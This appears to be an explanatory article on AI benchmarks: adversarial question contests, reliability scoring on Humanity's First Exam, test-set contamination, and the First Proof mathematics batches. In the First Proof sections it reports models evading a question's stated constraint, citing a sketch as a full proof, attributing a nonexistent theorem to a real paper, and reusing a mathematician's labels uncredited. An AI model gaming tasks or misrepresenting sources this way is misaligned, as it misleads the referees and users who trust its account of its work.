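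In the worked example for AdvScore, skilled people have a skill of 1 and skilled models have a skill of 0, and the margin between their chances of answering correctly is about 0.24. If the people's answers stay the same while the models improve, the margin falls to zero when the models reach a skill of 1. At a skill of 2, the models have an 82% chance of answering correctly, compared with 62% for the people, and the margin is −0.20.

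However, AdvScore lags behind the best model because it averages over all models with above-average skill. Organisers who want to know whether people can still beat the newest system should compute the margin for that system alone.

Refitting the statistical model also changes the estimates for the questions. If three new models all get a question wrong while weaker ones got it right, the question's discriminability and AdvScore both fall, regardless of any change in the margin between people and the best model. One remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty and discriminability once, from a fixed group of people and old models, and then estimate only the skill of each new participant.

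The published AdvScore series stops in 2024. In QANTA's 2025 tournaments, AI systems were clearly ahead of people on the bonus questions, but both the questions and the players were new, so these results can't extend the series.

### Right every time: Humanity's First Exam

A model can outperform people on average and still occasionally make absurd mistakes. Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to measure how often models make such mistakes on easy questions. The technical report, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), describes how the team started with embarrassing AI errors that people had shared on social media. The team assembled 500 trial prompts from these and other sources, sorted them into 23 basic skills, and then wrote new questions for each skill.

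Each of these *seed* questions had to be simple and relatable and test a single skill, and it had to be surprising that a leading model would fail it. Five models also tried each question four times, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team ran these checks in May and June 2026, and 321 seeds qualified.

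The final exam covers 20 of the skills. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each consisting of a seed and three variations with the same underlying logic. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them (the answer is 4).

Kelly and colleagues report three main scores:

- *pass@1* is the share of single tries that are right.
- *Family pass@4* measures whether a model can solve a family when it has four attempts at each prompt and doesn't have to succeed every time.
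- *Family pass⁴* measures whether it gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers out of 16.

The models had no web search or code, and each answered every prompt six times, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Six answers are more than the score needs, but they allow a better estimate. In the method that Kelly and colleagues build on, a prompt with c right answers out of six counts as

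C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

which is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all right. Six right answers count as 1, five as 1/3 and four as 1/15. If the four values in a family are multiplied together, a single mistake in 24 answers costs the model two thirds of the credit for that family. The top score, 92.4%, works out to 125.7 families out of 136, which isn't a whole number, so models do seem to get partial credit. It is therefore slightly wrong to say, as Faisal does, that the leader made a clean sweep of 92.4% of the families.

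GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 97.8% on single tries. The top five of the 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries and 100% on family pass@4. On family pass⁴, they scored only 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. (Rojas gives the average as 85.6%, which differs from the technical report.) The weakest model scored 18.6%.

### Mistakes come in clusters

How bad is 92.4%? If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance on every attempt and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right with a probability of

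0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

For models with single-try scores of 96% to 98%, the same calculation predicts 52% to 72%. The top five did much better than predicted, so their errors are not spread evenly over the exam.

A hypothetical model whose errors are concentrated in a few families would come close to all three of the leader's results. Suppose it never errs on nine tenths of the families and gets each prompt in the remaining tenth right 80% of the time. Its single-try score would be 98%, and it would almost always get at least one right answer in four attempts at a prompt. But its chance of getting all 16 answers right in a difficult family would be only about 3%, so its family pass⁴ would be just over 90%. On this reading, the leading models are reliable on most of these tasks and less reliable on a few, which is more useful to know than an average error rate of 2%.

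Most of the tasks that models do unreliably are visual. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Rojas reports that models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these tasks than on tasks involving text and symbols.

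The results don't show that people are better at the exam. The organisers kept only seeds that at least three of four human raters answered correctly. Even so, according to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can give 16 right answers in a row. Someone with a 90.8% chance each time would do so only 21% of the time if the errors were independent, though people's errors probably cluster too.

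Models also rank differently on reliability than on tests of expertise. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' overall index and HLE-Diamond, but its family pass⁴ is 73.7%, outside the top five. A lead and a gap that large are unlikely to be noise. The order of models a few points apart is uncertain, though, because with 136 families, a score near 86% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

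Google writes that leading models made significant progress on the exam over the six months before its launch. Some of the improvement over the five models used to choose the seeds may come from the selection itself, because a seed qualified only if at least one of those models got it wrong. But the filter was lenient. If each model had a 97% chance of answering a seed correctly, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one error in 20 tries. Many seeds may have qualified through a chance failure, so the five models' disadvantage could be small. Running those models again on the finished exam would show how large it is.

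The Kaggle contest is meant to keep the exam up to date with questions that current models get wrong. If Google adds such questions, scores will drop even though no model has become less reliable, and the new scores won't be comparable with the November ones. Google can still make comparisons over time by reporting results on the original 136 families separately and running a few older models on every new version.

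## What a contest can show that a fixed benchmark cannot

A model's score on a fixed benchmark can exceed its real ability for at least three reasons. The model may have memorised some of the questions, its developer may have trained it heavily on questions in the same format, or the developer may have made several versions and kept the one that scored best. New questions don't help equally with all of these:

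| Why the score is too high | What happens on new questions |
|---|---|
| Memorised questions | The advantage disappears, unless something very similar was already online |
| Training for the format | The advantage remains if the new questions use the same format |
| Keeping the best-scoring version | The part due to luck disappears |

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests them on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the best of the ten will score about 53.4% on average through luck alone. On new questions, that version would average 50%. This effect is probably smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right. It also returns if the developer uses the new questions to choose the next version.

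Training for the format is harder to deal with. A model that has practised on thousands of multiple-choice science questions will probably do better on new ones too, so this isn't overfitting to a benchmark. But the gain misleads anyone who takes the score as a measure of how well the model does science.

### Do models score lower on new questions?

The most direct test is to write new questions that match an old benchmark as closely as possible. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes such a test for GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new set, GSM1k. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's problems, which suggests memorisation. The leading models showed little or no drop.

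An easier test is to change the names in old questions. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced words in ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles generated by a script, changing "animal" to "angel", for example. Falcon3 10B, a small model, did significantly worse on the renamed puzzles, but two other small models did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 89.7% to 99.3% with the normal prompt, so renaming may have made the puzzles easier.

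In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported that some base models (models before their final stages of training) could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from 20 benchmarks. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

Giving no credit for memorised questions overcorrects, though. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a 1,000-question benchmark without memorising them, but has memorised 100 of the questions. It scores 73%. Giving it no credit for those 100 lowers the score to 63%, although it could have solved about 70 of them anyway. Leaving them out of the benchmark gives the correct score of 70%, provided they are about as hard as the rest.

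Researchers can also search training text for benchmark questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of MMLU's questions are contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training language models. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) report contamination in 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions and estimate that it raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject area. Their highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, probably comes from only nine questions, since the sample covered 57 subjects.

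Reddy M and Karmakar also hid an answer option or a word and asked six leading models to fill it in. They saw signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. This figure probably overstates memorisation, because a model can sometimes work out what is missing. If three options are 10, 20 and 30, the fourth may well be 40. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this kind of test to newly generated questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the missing parts much less often than on existing benchmarks, but the researchers suspect that the models could still infer some of them from patterns in the options.

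*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) estimates that a model trained on data containing just one copy of a test set can score higher on that test than it could with unlimited training on clean data. Further training on fresh data weakened the effect. The largest model in the study had only 344 million parameters, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in today's leading models.

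Organisers can't measure how much a model has memorised just by comparing its scores on an old quiz and on questions written to defeat it. If the model scores 90% on the quiz and 40% on the new questions, the gap may come entirely from the writers' efforts to make the questions hard. Organisers also need a third set of new questions, by similar writers who weren't trying to stump AI systems.

### Private questions and sealed answers

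New questions lose their main advantage once organisers publish them. Researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards, but as *M-GATE* (2026) points out, they can't undo it. *M-GATE* is a language benchmark with a public leaderboard and a private test set, and its makers release only examples outside the live test.

A private set stays useful for longer, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Several groups could find wrong answers in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers. Organisers can ask the company not to store them, but they have to trust it to comply.

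Organisers can publish the questions and keep only the answers sealed for a while. Anyone can then inspect the questions and try them on any system. If the organisers post the encrypted answers at the start, people can later check that nobody changed them. But the questions can be used for only one round, because everyone can read the answers once they are released.

### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests that began with research mathematics problems whose answers were sealed. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University started it because he felt that well-known demonstrations of AI in mathematics didn't reflect his experience as a mathematician. In the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule*, his colleague Martin Hairer says the group wanted to challenge the idea that AI had "solved" mathematics by doing well on Olympiad problems.

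*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used questions that its eleven organisers had encountered in their own research and had solved but not published. Most were lemmas, intermediate steps in a longer argument, with human proofs of about five pages or less. The organisers tested roughly 20 candidates on AI models and chose ten. A question qualified only if the models could restate it and their answers didn't reveal an existing solution that the organisers didn't know about. The contributor also had to agree to release a short enough proof, and nobody could contribute more than one question.

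First Proof's questions did not have to defeat a model, so a model could do well from the start. This makes First Proof a useful comparison for question-writing contests, where every question in the final set may be one that a model has already failed.

First Proof also asks for complete proofs, while every answer in FrontierMath is an integer or a symbolic expression. A computer can check such answers, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that this also makes the problems suitable for training models by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards right answers. FrontierMath is mostly private, but OpenAI, which funded it, has access to some of its problems and solutions.

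The organisers posted the ten questions and the encrypted answers on 5 February 2026 and released the answers on 13 February. In their own tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think answered two of the ten correctly. One answer, to a question about efficient computation, was better than the contributor's own, although she later found its main idea in an existing paper. The other question was a variant of a theorem its contributor had published in 2024.

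Other answers avoided the hard part. One question asked for a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, that would settle into a particular distribution. The models used a standard recipe that works for any distribution because it builds the desired formula into the probabilities, which the question had specifically ruled out. Another question turned out not to be entirely new, because Hairer had once posted a short sketch of the proof on his website. A model found the sketch and cited it as if it were a detailed proof.

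AI companies and members of the public had about a week to try the questions. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI first claimed that five of its proofs were probably correct, then six, though mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI had used a model still in training, and its staff had worked alongside mathematicians. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had helped.

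Even choosing between finished proofs can help a lot. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) describes an entry in which two AI agents wrote solutions without human intervention, and human experts then picked the solution they preferred for each problem. If each agent independently has a 40% chance of solving a problem, and the experts always recognise a correct proof, the entry has a 64% chance of solving it.

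### How the organisers judged proofs in June

For the second batch, the organisers ran all the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call AI models many times to work on a problem and check the result. Each system had one attempt and up to 24 hours for all ten problems.

This batch was still subject to some selection by model failure. The contributors first tried their problems on several models under an agreement that no data would be stored, and the models solved none of the ten that made it into the test. However, the organisers discarded only two candidates at this stage, both because the answer followed quickly from published work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available under that agreement, so they couldn't try it beforehand, and it later solved five of the ten.

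About 30 mathematicians graded the anonymous solutions, with two or three referees for each solution. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A proof with a mathematical gap could still pass with minor revisions if the referee was confident that a specialist could repair the gap without another review. Referees also had to pass any correct, comprehensible proof, however badly it was written or cited.

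As a result, some solutions passed even though a journal would have rejected them. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about a strip twisted into a Möbius band, closely related to one he had already solved in a published paper. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his proof, and some of them reused his labels without citing him.

Some failures were hard to spot. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived the answer in a few steps from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper doesn't contain that theorem, which was practically the statement the model had to prove.

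For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Guth's problem had taken him about two weeks at a third of his time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Another problem had taken two mathematicians four or five months, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. In February, Hairer had doubted that current types of models would suddenly produce genuinely new insights. In June, referees judged one AI proof, for a problem about a randomly disturbed equation, to be novel and essentially flawless.

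### The October results

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and scored correctness, writing and attribution separately. The organisers also introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system should answer only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness results for all five systems. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

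| System | Built on | Problems solved out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several models, including GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (it declined to answer five) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that running GPT-6 Astra on all of them cost $36, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

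First Proof also reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June. The June report lists six passes for ProofCouncil, not seven. The organisers presumably counted a seventh problem that they thought it would probably have solved but that it couldn't submit because of a technical fault. A rise from five to seven on two different sets of ten problems could easily be chance. The October problems may also have been harder because their proofs were longer, in which case the comparison understates the improvement.

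The October problems have already become a fixed benchmark. The paper *Continual Graph Memory* tested its own system on the same ten problems after the organisers published the solutions on 14 October. The system's input did not include the answers, and another language model compared its results with the published ones. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is much weaker than having referees read the proofs. The organisers plan a new batch for January 2027.

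### What a wrong answer proves

A valid stumping question proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how often it matters. Suppose model A is easily misled by decoy clues, which appear in one ordinary question in 1,000, while model B makes mistakes with units, which appear in one in 20. If contest writers discover the decoy trick first, A may fail most of their questions and B may pass them, even though B would make far more mistakes in ordinary use.

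A model that fails 90% of the questions in a contest set could still be wrong less than 10% of the time when someone uses it at work, because the writers may have thrown away hundreds of questions that it answered correctly.

Writers may fail to stump a model because they were poorly paid or didn't know the subjects where it is weak.

### For and against human adversaries

Human adversaries are very good at finding rare weaknesses. If a weakness affects one ordinary question in 1,000, a random test of 200 questions has only an 18% chance of including any such question, but a writer who suspects the weakness can test for it directly.

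*Dynabench* argues that models can do extremely well on benchmarks and still fail on simple examples that people write. *Adversarial NLI* reports that even non-experts were remarkably creative at exploiting a model's weaknesses. Training on their examples also produced the best results at the time on older tests of the same task. This suggests that the weaknesses they found mattered beyond the contest, though some of the gain may have come from having more training data.

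Boyd-Graber's group also tests the questions on people, as it did in 2018, so that a low AI score can't simply mean the questions were too hard for everyone.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that ordinary benchmarks were failing, because unreliable and biased systems scored so highly that better systems had little room to show improvement. But they argue that adversarial test sets only guarantee low scores for current models and obscure the abilities that researchers want to measure. They instead recommend better-designed and larger datasets, more reliable answers, and more attention to social bias.

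In a contest on reading comprehension, if the target model handles negation well, writers will abandon questions about negation and the final set will contain hardly any. A later model could be terrible at negation and still get a good score, because the set measures only the parts of reading comprehension that the target model handled badly.

Supporters can answer some of these criticisms by reporting results on ordinary questions alongside the contest questions, and by sorting the stumping questions by skill so that readers know what a model got wrong. But Bowman and Dahl are right that writing questions against a model doesn't by itself make the answer key more reliable, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam showed. Phang and colleagues also found that choosing questions that a model fails can change how models rank.

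Bowman and Dahl's criticism applies most strongly when organisers present a contest score as a measure of general ability. It applies much less when organisers use the contest to find weaknesses, because one good question can reveal a weakness even if the whole set is unrepresentative. First Proof avoids much of the selection problem, but with only ten problems it falls short of Bowman and Dahl's requirement on size. A system that solves seven of the ten could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

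### Contest scores and ordinary use

No published study seems to examine whether models that do better in question-writing contests also do better in ordinary use. Researchers could test this by taking a random sample of real requests, having experts grade several models' responses, and comparing the ranking with the models' contest results. They would need enough models to separate the effect of contest skill from general improvement, since newer models tend to be better at both.

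They would also have to say what counts as doing well. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a useful list for mathematics: cost, amount of human supervision, kind of task, field, success rate, and quality of the result. The claim "AI can do research mathematics" could be true or false depending on these details.

First Proof is closer to ordinary use than a quiz is, because its problems came from mathematicians' real work. But the mathematicians chose problems with short proofs and stated them precisely, while much of their work is finding a good question and developing the ideas needed to approach it. Moskowitz reports that one mathematician used AI to generate 100 questions over several months and found one of them really good.

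A mathematician using AI on an unsolved problem also has no known answer to compare with. In the June test, 17 of the 39 submitted proofs passed, and expert referees had to determine which ones. Abouzaid said one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check.
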